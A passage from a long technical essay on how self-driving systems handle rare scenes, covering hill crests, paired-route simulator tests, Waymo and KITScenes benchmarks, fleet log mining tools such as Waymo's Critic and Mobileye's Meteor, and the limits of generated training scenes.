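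Waymo merges specialised programs into fewer, larger models in the hope that what they learn from some scenes will carry over to others. It says this approach benefits from the same scaling laws as language models. But it also says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, so it doesn't expect mileage alone to be enough.

General pretraining could provide knowledge that no driving log contains. *FROST-Drive* (Dong, 2026) tested a planner that used the image-processing part of a vision-language model. The planner did better on a set of rare Waymo scenes when that part was left unchanged than when it was also retrained on driving data. This suggests that knowledge from outside driving helped, and that training on driving can erode it.

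*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on unfamiliar rare scenes than conventional models, though one of the three reasoning models scored below two of the conventional ones, and all the models had limited success. Some knowledge clearly carries over between scenes. But the disagreement with Mobileye is about how quickly a fleet's failures decline as its mileage grows, and neither experiment measured that.

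### Familiar things in new combinations

Carry-over is least dependable when a small detail changes what the car should do. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign, which means one thing on a fixed pole and another in a construction worker's hand. Similarly, a car must stay where it is when a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, but can disregard the paddle when the guard lets it hang loosely. A school bus's stop sign applies only when it is extended. A car does not have to stop for a large stop sign printed on the T-shirt of a student at a street corner.

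A network could recognise every object in these scenes and still choose the wrong action. More pictures of stop signs wouldn't necessarily help, because the network has to learn how the sign relates to the person and the place. Generalising might even do harm when two scenes look similar but require different responses.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of elements in them. One hundred familiar elements, such as a cyclist, a puddle or a traffic cone, can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 3.9 million sets of four. Most of these combinations don't change what the car should do, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that do.

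Koopman thinks the industry will probably not solve this problem through training in the foreseeable future. He expects artificially generated data to help with some combinations, but not enough. He considers the realistic aim to be catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, and estimates that even this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Which surprises can engineers list?

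Engineers can test a car on a rare scene without waiting for it to occur on the road if they think of it in advance. They list hazards and test the car on each one. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry safety standards put too much emphasis on hazards that somebody has specifically identified. The standards also assume that a human is supervising, but a driverless car has to handle whatever it encounters by itself.

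A list of scenes to test leaves out those nobody thought of, and people are especially likely to overlook what they find easy, such as driving over a hill crest in clear weather. An engineer would not learn from records of human crashes that a self-driving car might stop there.

Once somebody thinks of crests, however, they are easy to list. Software can take the height of every street at short intervals, find where the slope changes, and use sight-distance formulas to calculate how much road a camera would have in view. Engineers could then pick out every crest where the view is shorter than the car's stopping distance. The heights have to be closely spaced, since measurements 30 m apart could make a sharp crest look gentle.

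If a city has 200 such crests, engineers can drive a test car over all of them in a few days, whereas ordinary trips might miss some for years. One crossing wouldn't cover every kind of weather, light and traffic, but engineers could repeat the trip or vary the scene in simulation.

Other surprises can be listed because someone already records where or when they happen. Koopman mentions foot races, Halloween and the disorder outside schools on the first day of term, all of which happen on dates marked in a calendar. Local customs are harder to list. In Pittsburgh, residents reserve parking spaces by putting chairs in the street, which a newcomer would learn only from locals or by seeing the chairs.

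Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are more optimistic and call the long tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". That may be true of kinds of scene that appear in recordings or that a person or a language model can describe in advance. It is harder to believe of a scene Koopman once came across while driving. A person was standing at the side of the road and a dog was in the middle of it, with an apparently clear gap between them. He slowed down because something felt wrong, then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs. It was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see, which stretched across the gap he had been about to drive through.

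## What controlled tests find

Researchers can create a rare scene instead of waiting for a car to come across one, and they can change one thing in it at a time.

### Pairs of routes

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) extended the approach of their earlier work on the planner PlanT 2.0. They built 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with both routes in a pair using the same stretch of road and the same traffic. One route contains a standard CARLA situation or nothing unusual, and the other has a single change, such as a zebra in place of a crossing pedestrian. The routes average 219 m, short enough to trace a failure to one situation.

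Earlier CARLA benchmarks typically tested models on the kinds of scenes they had trained on, so a high score could come from memorization. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its new scenes but allow general pretraining on images and text.

Some of the 17 kinds of change should make no difference to the driving, such as roadworks in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop. Others replace an obstacle the car has to steer around or brake for with an unfamiliar version. The most demanding require behaviour that is rare or absent in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

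The test is closed-loop, meaning the model drives the simulated car and its actions change what it sees next. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned models three times each and compared them with a rule-based program. The table gives the share of routes each one completed successfully.

| Model | Input | Ordinary routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
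| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion (vision-language) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo (vision-language) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to each model's original rate. The rule-based program, which the researchers had extended to handle the new scenes, hardly got worse. It doesn't have to recognise anything in an image, so its score shows only that the routes can be completed.

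Gerstenecker and colleagues also broke down a combined score by type of scene for the four strongest learned models (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). This score is the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. It fell by 54% when a scene required new behaviour, by 34% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 7% when it had to brake for something unfamiliar. Irrelevant objects lowered it by about 4%.

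The last figure may understate the problem of needless stops, because a car that brakes for nothing and then drives on can still finish its route, and the mistake would barely lower its score. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way. It and SimLingo both drove about 10% more slowly when irrelevant objects were present.

### Printed roads and missing cones

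The most complete failure involved a wall across the road. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size photograph of a road on it. The four strongest models each scored about 100 on the same routes without the wall and 0 with it. Several treated the photograph as more road. SimLingo fitted its planned path to the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture. TransFuser++ also failed to stop, although it has lidar, which can detect a solid surface regardless of what is printed on it.

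The drop from 100 to 0 doesn't show that every model failed to recognise the wall. The comparison route is an empty road, but at the wall the car has to wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. The training scenes contained only obstacles that a car could get past, so a model might recognise the wall and still respond wrongly. In another scene, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the whole road but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. The Waymo car that slowed for floodwater and then drove into it may have failed in a similar way.

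Gerstenecker and colleagues were surprised that models ignored objects plainly visible in the lidar data. TransFuser++ had a combined score of 23 on large, unfamiliar obstacles, and the other three models scored below 12. Many of the new scenes use objects from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so strange graphics probably don't explain the failures.

In the roadworks scenes, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they left the sign and removed the cones, although it receives the exact position of every object. The planners had apparently learned to rely on different parts of the roadworks rather than check whether the lane was free. PlanT 2.0 had shown the same dependence on cones in the earlier open-loop tests, and these results show that the shortcut also affects its driving.

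The models sometimes handled unfamiliar things better when they partly resembled familiar ones. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD tended to place its pedestrian box around an animal's legs. However, SimLingo collided in 87% of cases when people were walking along the lane, and its text output often described a nonexistent car or cyclist.

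Some of the results for individual kinds of change are fragile because the 100 pairs are split among 17 kinds, or about six pairs each. UniAD's combined score for steering around unfamiliar obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. The large drops are more convincing because they occurred in several models with different designs.

The design keeps the shape of the road fixed within each pair, so the results are only indirectly relevant to a hill crest. They make it more plausible that a network would react badly to an odd arrangement of road and sky, since these models relied more on familiar patterns than on where the free space was. But when something unfamiliar appeared, the models mostly kept driving along their lane. A car that did the same at a crest would go straight over it, which would be a problem only if something were blocking the far side.

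### How to score a rare scene

CARLA's images are not fully realistic, so other researchers use recordings of real traffic. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each that Waymo selected from its driving logs. The segments include roadworks, animals, debris, cyclists losing control and vehicles cutting in.

According to the paper, such situations make up less than 0.03% of driving. The team searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Automated rules and a vision-language model narrowed these to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. That leaves roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.032% of the total, so "about 0.03%" would be more accurate. At that rate, which is one mile in every 3,100, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles. Most of these scenes are therefore far more common than the failures that occur once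 in 10 million miles.

A model receives the car's recent movements and images from eight cameras, and proposes a path for the next five seconds. The test is open-loop, meaning the car in the recording does not follow that path.

Researchers have usually scored such tests by the average distance between the proposed path and the recorded one. This works fairly well when only one path is sensible. But suppose a sofa is lying in the road and the recorded driver passed 2 m to the left of it. A plan that passes 2 m to the right is also safe, but it is 4 m from the recorded path. A plan that hits the sofa is only 2 m away, so it gets a better score.

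Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to judge several possible paths. For the moment when the car must make a decision, another model generates up to 64 paths. The raters choose three, including at least one good path, and score them. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults occur together.

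A tested model gets the rating of whichever of the three paths its plan matches best. At 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the plan may be up to 1.8 m to the side of the rated path and 7.2 m ahead of or behind it after five seconds, with tighter limits at lower speeds. Outside these limits, the score is

s × 0.1^(r − 1),

where s is the path's rating and r is how far off the plan is, divided by the permitted distance. A plan that ends 9 m short of a path rated 10 has r = 9/7.2 = 1.25, which gives 5.6. The final score averages the results at three and five seconds and then raises anything below 4 to 4.

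This is fairer than distance alone, but it still distinguishes poorly between bad plans. If the hypothetical car planned to stop well short of the crest and none of the rated paths stopped there, it would score 4, but a plan that ended in a serious crash could also score 4. The deduction for a safety problem is also only twice that for unnecessary braking, whereas in the earlier threshold example a missed hazard was 99 times as bad as a needless stop.

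The new score changes the ranking considerably. It was only mildly related to average distance error across 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard. The model WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but scored lower than most of the others, while HMVLM had a larger distance error than many and a score near the top.

### What models write and what they do

Models may train on 2,037 of the segments in WOD-E2E before the test, so its scenes are rare but not necessarily out-of-distribution. KITScenes LongTail, the dataset in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tests unfamiliar scenes better because the researchers ran existing driving models on it without further training. Its 1,000 nine-second recordings from south-west Germany include road closures, accidents, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

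The scoring is broadly similar to Waymo's. A plan earns up to 10 for driving like the expert, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction, and 0 for a crash. A plan that matches none of the reference paths gets 3.5, and jerky or winding paths lose points. The researchers checked the score against closed-loop driving in CARLA and found a correlation of 0.59, which is stronger than the correlation for distance error but leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

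In the table below, the first three models do not write out reasoning. The last column gives the share of scenes in which the planned path included all of the model's stated actions.

| Model | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | 2.74 | – | – |
| UniAD | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
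| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |

An inconsistent model might write that it will slow down and steer left because part of its lane is closed, then plan to continue straight at the same speed. To detect this, a program sorts the steering and acceleration described in the text into categories and compares each with the planned path, once for the first three seconds and once for the last two. A scene is fully consistent only if all four comparisons match, which is a strict standard. Alpamayo 2's planned path matched 56% of the individual actions it described, but matched all four in only 14% of scenes.

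The researchers also tested six general-purpose and robotics models, and none of the ten was fully consistent in much more than half the scenes. For eight of the ten, a simple program that carried out the written actions scored better than the model's own path. Their written plans were usually sensible, but their paths did not follow them. The other two, the Alpamayo models, planned better paths than they described.

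Removing the reasoning made little difference. Three of the four driving models scored slightly higher without it and one scored slightly lower, and most of these changes were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The researchers then increased the randomness of Alpamayo's text until it was nonsense. The planned paths got only moderately worse, probably because the part of the model that produces them can still use the camera images directly.

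If a car stops needlessly below a crest after generating a statement that the road ends ahead, the statement may describe the real cause, or the car might have stopped without it. Engineers investigating the stop would have to remove or change the statement and rerun the scene to find out.

### Alpamayo 1.5 in India and northern Europe

Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, came second among the seven driving models on the German recordings. Yoo, Huang and colleagues tested it, again without further training, on recordings from India and from bad weather in northern Europe (*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, 2026). It misread traffic lights, misjudged which road users mattered most, and struggled with unpredictable traffic.

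The paper describes these failures as systematic, but it shows only a few examples and gives no failure rate. It argues that researchers rely too heavily on a handful of datasets and neglect more than 600 others, so there was a reason to pick striking failures. The examples do show that a model can do relatively well on unfamiliar German roads and still misread ordinary things elsewhere.

Yoo and colleagues report results for three other vision-language models on an easier task, naming the weather in images from the northern European recordings. The models were right 95% or 96% of the time in dense daytime fog, but only 4% to 9% of the time in light fog at night. People might also disagree about what counts as light fog, and a car can drive well without naming the weather. Still, a developer who tested only dense daytime fog would have greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on this task.

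### How one mistake leads to another

An open-loop test is cheaper and uses real images, but those images follow the human driver's route, so a bad plan doesn't change the next image the way it would on the road.

If a model steers slightly too far to the right, the car can end up at an angle near the kerb. Human drivers rarely get into that position, so the training data has few examples of how to get out of it. This makes the model's next plan less reliable, and it may take the car even further from anything in the data.

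If the chance of a first mistake is ε at each decision, an open-loop test of T decisions will contain about εT mistakes. In the worst case on the road, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then about

εT² / 2,

provided that εT is small. With ε = 0.001 and 100 decisions, the open-loop test would show 0.1 mistakes on average and the drive would contain about 5. Real systems often recover, so the true number should lie somewhere in between.

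A car that stops at a crest might stay stopped because its training data would contain almost no examples of setting off again from there. Human drivers hardly ever stop 20 m below the top of an open road. When a recorded car is stationary, the driver usually has a good reason to wait, so a network could learn that a stationary car should stay where it is. A brief misreading of the skyline would then turn into a long stop. This is speculation about a hypothetical car, but only a closed-loop test could reveal such a mechanism.

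In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) prefer closed-loop results because they include the car's ability to recover. Their system uses one vision-language model to reason about the scene and write an instruction, and a second to turn the instruction into a path. In one simulated example, both SteerVLA and SimLingo produced an instruction to slow down behind a blue vehicle. SteerVLA slowed at once, but SimLingo slowed late and hit the vehicle. The two plans might have looked nearly the same in a single recorded frame, but each moment of delay brought SimLingo closer to the vehicle and left it less room to correct the mistake.

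### Do vision-language-action models generalise better?

The best evidence for vision-language-action models comes from the German recordings. The four reasoning models averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the three conventional ones 3.2, and the best reasoning model beat the best conventional one by about 1.5 points. But Alpamayo 2's average of 5.06 is only about a third of the way from the score for ignoring the navigation instruction to the score for doing the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed. Its median was 3.5, the default score for a plan that matches none of the references. AutoVLA scored lower than two of the conventional models.

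In 2025 results on WOD-E2E, Poutine, a vision-language model, scored 7.99, the highest of the models that Xu and colleagues describe in detail. UniPlan, which does not use a language model, scored 7.78. Poutine's training also used the raters' score as the reward, which may explain some or all of the difference. AutoVLA scored 7.56, almost the same as Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight conventional model (7.54).

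*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports better planning on the same dataset when a conventional planner also receives notes about hazards from a larger vision-language model. The vision-language model wrote the notes in advance, so the result is stronger evidence that its knowledge helps planning than that it can be used in a moving car.

The gains for SteerVLA look larger. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenes in CARLA, it had a driving score of 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo. On 11 kinds of rare scene from the same set, the gap was 8.04 points. But SimLingo is also a vision-language-action model, so the comparison shows only that one such design beats another. Gao and colleagues found that dividing the work between two models accounted for 2.87 points of the overall gain, and more detailed training text for the other 1.90. Gerstenecker and colleagues criticise Bench2Drive,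 among other benchmarks, for reusing training scenes, so SteerVLA's success on it may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to produce a plan on the researchers' hardware, though they had not tried to make it faster. The simulator pauses until the plan is ready, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 m in that time.

The pairs of routes provide the clearest evidence against a general advantage for vision-language models. SimLingo's combined score fell by 23.1% on the changed routes, compared with 16.5% for TransFuser++ and 15.1% for HiP-AD, neither of which uses a language model. Orion, the other vision-language model, lost only 7.7%, but its score on the original routes was much lower. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SimLingo, which had one camera, while HiP-AD had six and TransFuser++ had lidar. Still, SimLingo drove into a photograph of a road despite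 its general knowledge from images and text.

Some recent vision-language-action models seem to plan better paths than older models in rare recorded scenes. It is much less clear that their reasoning is responsible, because they did about as well without it. They also differ from the older models in size and training data, and either could explain the improvement. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without reasoning and have both drive through scenes that neither had trained on.

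### Research models and missing hills

These tests did not use the software that drives a Waymo or a Tesla. SteerVLA's simulator version uses small language models with about a billion parameters each and a single front camera. Waymo has far more driving data, as well as lidar, detailed maps and a separate layer that checks each path. A Waymo might stop for a wall that TransFuser++ drove into, but outsiders can't confirm this because they can't run the deployed software through the same scenes.

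Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that a system has to be robust in CARLA before anyone can expect it to be robust outside, though they do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. Their argument is reasonable for models that learned to drive in CARLA, but a system trained only on real images might fail there because of the graphics and still drive well on the road. Xu and colleagues used recordings because simulating realistic camera images takes too much computing power, so they could not observe what happens after a mistake.

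These tests also reveal little about steep roads. None of the 11 categories in WOD-E2E covers gradients, and the dataset doesn't identify its cities, so a researcher can't select the San Francisco scenes by city. Some of the German recordings come from the hilly Black Forest, but the researchers group their results by other features, such as weather and roadworks. They also flatten the driven paths into a view from above, which removes the height of the road.

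Earlier studies tested perception and planning separately. Nyberg and colleagues tested planning on a simulated crest with perfect perception, and the 3D-LaneNet study tested perception on hilly synthetic roads without a planner. A needless stop at a crest could depend on how perception and planning interact, which neither test would show.

A pair of routes in the style of Fail2Drive could test both at once. The routes would have the same buildings, traffic and light, but one street would be level and the other would rise to a sharp crest. The existing pairs keep the road fixed, so researchers would have to build the hill. They would also need to record every hard brake and stop, however brief, because a car that pauses for ten seconds and then drives over the crest would still complete the route. They could then repeat the test with a stalled van just beyond the crest, to check that a model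 that drives over an empty hill without stopping can also stop when it has to.

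## How developers search for failures

A fleet records far more driving than anyone could watch. The data-labelling company Kognic estimates in *Mining Edge Cases from Fleet Data* that a single self-driving car can generate up to 4 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, so a fleet of 1,000 could produce 4 petabytes. Developers therefore use software to select the moments worth reviewing. Most public information about these tools comes from the companies that built them, and outsiders have been able to test only a few.

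### Flagging moments in the logs

The simplest triggers require no understanding of the scene. A program can flag every moment when the car brakes harder than, say, 4 m/s². This would catch an unnecessary hard stop at a hill crest, but also every justified one, and it would miss a car that drives between cones at a steady speed. In a supervised car, the program can also flag whenever the driver takes over. If drivers keep pressing the accelerator at the same crest, the software is probably hesitating there. A driverless car has no driver to take over, but the program can flag its requests for remote assistance instead.

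Disagreement between models can reveal mistakes that nobody noticed during the drive. Engineers run a second network, perhaps one too large for the car's computer, on recordings from the car and flag the moments when the two networks' outputs differ. If the car's network marks an obstacle at the crest of a hill and the larger one marks open road, at least one of them is wrong. The method fails when both networks make the same mistake, which is more likely if they were trained on the same data.

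Waymo also uses a network called the Critic to evaluate driving quality. According to Waymo, the Critic analyzes the millions of miles that its cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It flags uncomfortable braking as well as dangerous or illegal driving, so it could detect needless stops missing from public records. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better response to the same event and adds it to the training data. It then tests the retrained software in simulation, using the Critic to check the fix. Waymo says it releases the software to the fleet only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

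Waymo argues that without a good Critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo adapted the driving software, the Critic and the simulator from the same foundation model, so all three may share blind spots. If that model misinterprets hill crests, the Critic might approve a needless stop and later approve a repair that doesn't work. However, the Critic has the benefit of hindsight, because a recording usually continues until the car has crossed the hill.

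Waymo does not report how many failures the Critic misses. The recalls are the closest thing to an outside check, and they show that the process can fail. Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the June update.

### Finding similar clips

One flagged moment is rarely enough to train on, so engineers look for others like it. Simple tags are too coarse for this search. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) points out that a tag such as "rain" doesn't distinguish a merely wet road from one where a car could lose its grip.

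A more precise method turns a written request into a small program. *RefAV*, by Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, introduced a system of the same name that does this, and *SMc2f* (2026) explains how it works. A language model assembles the program from a library of simple functions. The program might find all the cyclists in a log, then keep those with a car close behind. It searches the recorded positions of road users instead of the images.

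*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) describes several ways such a search can go wrong. "Passing" and "overtaking" may require different conditions, and the recorded tracks may break off or swap one road user for another. Some requests also depend on things that only the images show, such as a hill crest, which has no track because it is not a road user. AutoMine therefore adds functions that consult a vision-language model, and it uses the results of each search to correct the program.

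Outsiders can fairly easily test methods for searching driving logs. Argoverse's *AV2 2025 Scenario Mining Challenge Announcement* offers competitors 10,000 written queries. The challenge uses only 1,000 logs of 15 seconds each, or about four hours of driving, so a method that does well might still work poorly on a company's full archive.

A third method relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a network computes for each clip so that similar scenes get similar numbers. Engineers can then search with an example clip or a sentence. In 2022, Intel described a text search of Mobileye's 200 petabytes of driving data that could find scenes such as a low sun that looks like a traffic light. The robotaxi developer Motional has a search engine called Omnitag, which accepts requests such as "emergency vehicle approaching behind with a construction site nearby".

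Software can also look for rare scenes without being told what kind to find. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) does this by counting how often each element appears in written descriptions of driving scenes. An aeroplane on the road would get a high rarity score, but the crest of a hill might not, because roads, hills and sky are all common.

### How Motional selected 20,000 clips

Researchers at Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles, built a public dataset of rare events, described in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They started with more than 100,000 30-second clips from logs that engineers had already filtered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip from 1 (ordinary) to 10 (extremely rare and dangerous), using one front-camera image per second. Human experts then checked the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 81.72% of them. They marked the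 moment when the car had to make a decision and kept the 10 seconds on either side.

Motional selected 20,000 clips, about 105 hours of driving, from 10,000 hours of human driving, according to *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026). That is about 1%, compared with the 0.03% that Waymo kept for its own dataset of rare scenes, so many of the events in Motional's clips are not very rare. Only 0.4% of the clips, or about 80, scored 9 or 10.

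The experts agreed that 81.72% of the high-scoring clips they checked were worth keeping, but this figure doesn't measure how many good clips Gemini missed. If the 20,000 clips are 81.72% of those checked, the experts looked at about 24,500 and left more than 75,000 unchecked. If even 5% of the unchecked clips showed rare events, the search missed nearly 3,800 clips, or about one in six of all those with rare events. The researchers could estimate how many it missed by checking a random sample of a few hundred low-scoring clips.

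They also counted a clip as a rare event only if something unusual made the driver brake, yield, change lanes or otherwise react. This rule helps collect examples of how people handle difficult scenes, but it is a poor way to find scenes that are difficult for software. If a person drives over a steep crest without slowing down, the clip looks uneventful, even though the image might be very unlike those a network was trained on. A clip in which the driver fails to notice a hazard would also get a low score.

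Motional has driven extensively in Pittsburgh, so its logs probably include steep crests. None of Gemini's 14 categories covers gradients, though a crest that made the driver slow down might count as limited visibility.

The annotations describe where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and whether other actions would have been safe, unsafe or merely worse. Stopping below an open crest would presumably count as merely worse. Gemini drafted the annotations, and human reviewers checked them. Before making corrections, the reviewers agreed with 84.69% of the explanations and 76.11% of the judgments about other actions.

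To explain a decision, Gemini also received the path the car went on to take, with instructions to treat that path as correct and to interpret any conflicting evidence in a way that justified it. This is a reasonable shortcut when a competent person is driving. But if a company used the same instructions on a robotaxi's needless stop, the model might invent an obstacle to explain it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human checking cannot remove all such hindsight effects.

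The annotations seem to help. Adding them to a planner's training raised its score from 65 to 73 out of 100, although the planner wrote out no reasoning during the test. However, the test was open-loop and used clips from the same collection.

### Mobileye's Meteor

Motional's method starts with scenes that made a human driver react, whereas Mobileye's tool Meteor starts with a network's mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor as an AI agent that does the work of a data scientist. It searches an archive of millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for visibility, rarity and complexity. The archive also has embeddings for whole clips, single frames and individual objects.

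In one example, the network failed to detect some pedestrians, and Meteor hypothesized that it did worse when a pedestrian's head, torso or legs were hidden. Meteor then searched the archive for phrases such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood", ranked the results, and ran the network on the most informative ones. If the network does significantly worse on such images than on average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and adds examples to the training data.

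Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua express the goal as

min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

Here x is the sensor input, y is the correct answer, and f_θ(x) is the output of a network with weights θ. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the output is. G(s) supplies variations of a scenario s, such as a motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and E is the average loss over those variations. The maximum selects the scenario with the highest average loss, and the minimum means training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Meteor then looks for the new worst scenario.

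Training on the average loss gives rare scenarios little weight. An older method called boosting concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, but a single example can have a high loss just because its label is wrong. Suppose a mislabelled photograph has a loss of 9 while similar photographs average 0.2, and images of steep crests average 4. Boosting would concentrate on the mislabelled photograph, but Meteor's objective would select the crests because their average loss is higher than that of the photographs similar to the mislabelled one.

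The maximum doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs. It also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake does, unless the loss includes harm, so a needless stop on a quiet street could take priority over a missed pedestrian. Since no agent can test every scenario, Meteor can find only the worst of those it tries.

Its test of a hypothesis also seems fairly weak. Images of partly hidden pedestrians may be harder for other reasons, such as poor light or distance, in which case the network would do worse than average on them even if hidden legs were not the problem. A better comparison would use the same pedestrians with and without their legs visible, much like the paired routes in Fail2Drive.

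### Failures that do not recur

Meteor is designed to ignore what Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so unusual that they are essentially unrepeatable. A failure that doesn't recur may come from a wrong label or a momentary fault in the image, and training heavily on it could make the network worse. Engineers would also have no similar cases for testing a repair.

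But a failure can look unrepeatable only because the archive is too small. Five million hours at an average of 30 mph would cover 150 million miles. A scene that occurs once in 100 million miles would appear in the archive once or twice, too few times to test for a pattern. Waymo's cars, which drive about 50 million miles a quarter, would encounter it about every six months. If there are thousands of such scenes, they could account for much of the risk that remains after Meteor deals with the more common ones.

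Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, but a network might also fail repeatedly because of a combination of camera tilt, glare and road texture that has no obvious name. Failures at hill crests are easier to name because they fit a category that Meteor already finds, "Drivable terrain that looks like a hazard". However, Meteor starts with failures on the training set, so it has no failures at steep crests to investigate if that set contains no steep crests.

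Mobileye presents Meteor as a way to avoid the slow improvement it expects from simply adding more data. But the company gives no figures for how much the tool has reduced failures, and no outside group appears to have tested it.

### Can developers trust a generated scene?

Developers can generate more examples of a failure when the archive has too few. Mobileye's Genario produces synthetic video of failures that Meteor has confirmed, with different lighting, weather, road layouts and obstacles.

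In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data (Waymo, 2026). It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a wide range of videos and generates interactive 3D environments. Waymo's engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, rearrange the road and its traffic, or send the simulated car along a different route. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac and a drive up a steep street among motorcyclists.

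Simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive tend to break down when the car leaves the original route, because there is no recording of what its sensors would detect there. A generative model can fill the gaps, but only with predictions. Waymo argues that these predictions can be trusted because Genie 3 was trained on data about many things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. This is plausible for an elephant's appearance, since many videos show elephants. But Waymo probably has few or no lidar recordings of elephants, so the generated lidar data must be largely extrapolation.

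Such extrapolation warrants caution. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that generative models often do well on familiar kinds of data but much worse on unfamiliar ones, including roads with a different layout. A generated scene can also look realistic but behave wrongly. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) cites research in which models with high visual quality failed to respond correctly to the car's own movements.

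Researchers often evaluate generators on ordinary scenes. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), for example, measured image quality and how well perception software worked on generated versions of scenes from nuScenes, a standard set of driving recordings. High scores on such tests don't show that a generator can produce a realistic flood or hill crest.

Generated video can show a robot succeeding at a task it actually failed, and similar errors could occur in driving. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a benchmark test in which a robot arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but the generated video showed the arm lifting it. Seven leading models routinely made this type of error, which O'Shei attributes to training data that mostly shows successful attempts. Driving logs also contain few crashes, so a generator trained on them might show a car squeezing past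 an obstacle that it would have hit in reality.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports a strong correlation between control programs' performance in a simulator and their performance on real robots. But the 20 starting positions for each task came from the simulator's training distribution, so the study didn't test whether the correlation holds in unfamiliar scenes.

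The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Mobileye's account of Genario has no validation figures either. One convincing test would be to keep some real incidents out of a generator's training, give the generator the first few seconds of each incident and the car's actions, and compare the generated outcome with what happened.

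Two months after Waymo published its simulated flood, one of its cars drove into a real flood. Being able to generate a kind of scene doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle it. The generator may not have caused the failure, though, because outsiders don't know whether Waymo had trained its cars on simulated floods or whether any of the simulations resembled that road.

### An example: searching for hill crests

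The following example shows how these methods could work together on the hill crest. The numbers are invented, and the example does not describe any company's actual process.

Suppose engineers use elevation data to find 200 steep crests in a city. They compare the list with the fleet's position logs and find that the cars have made 40,000 passes over these crests but have never crossed 15 of them. The logs also show that the cars braked hard 12 times with nothing in the way, each time at a different crest. On 40,000 passes along similar but level streets, the cars braked needlessly only twice. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, and a map error at one location couldn't explain it.

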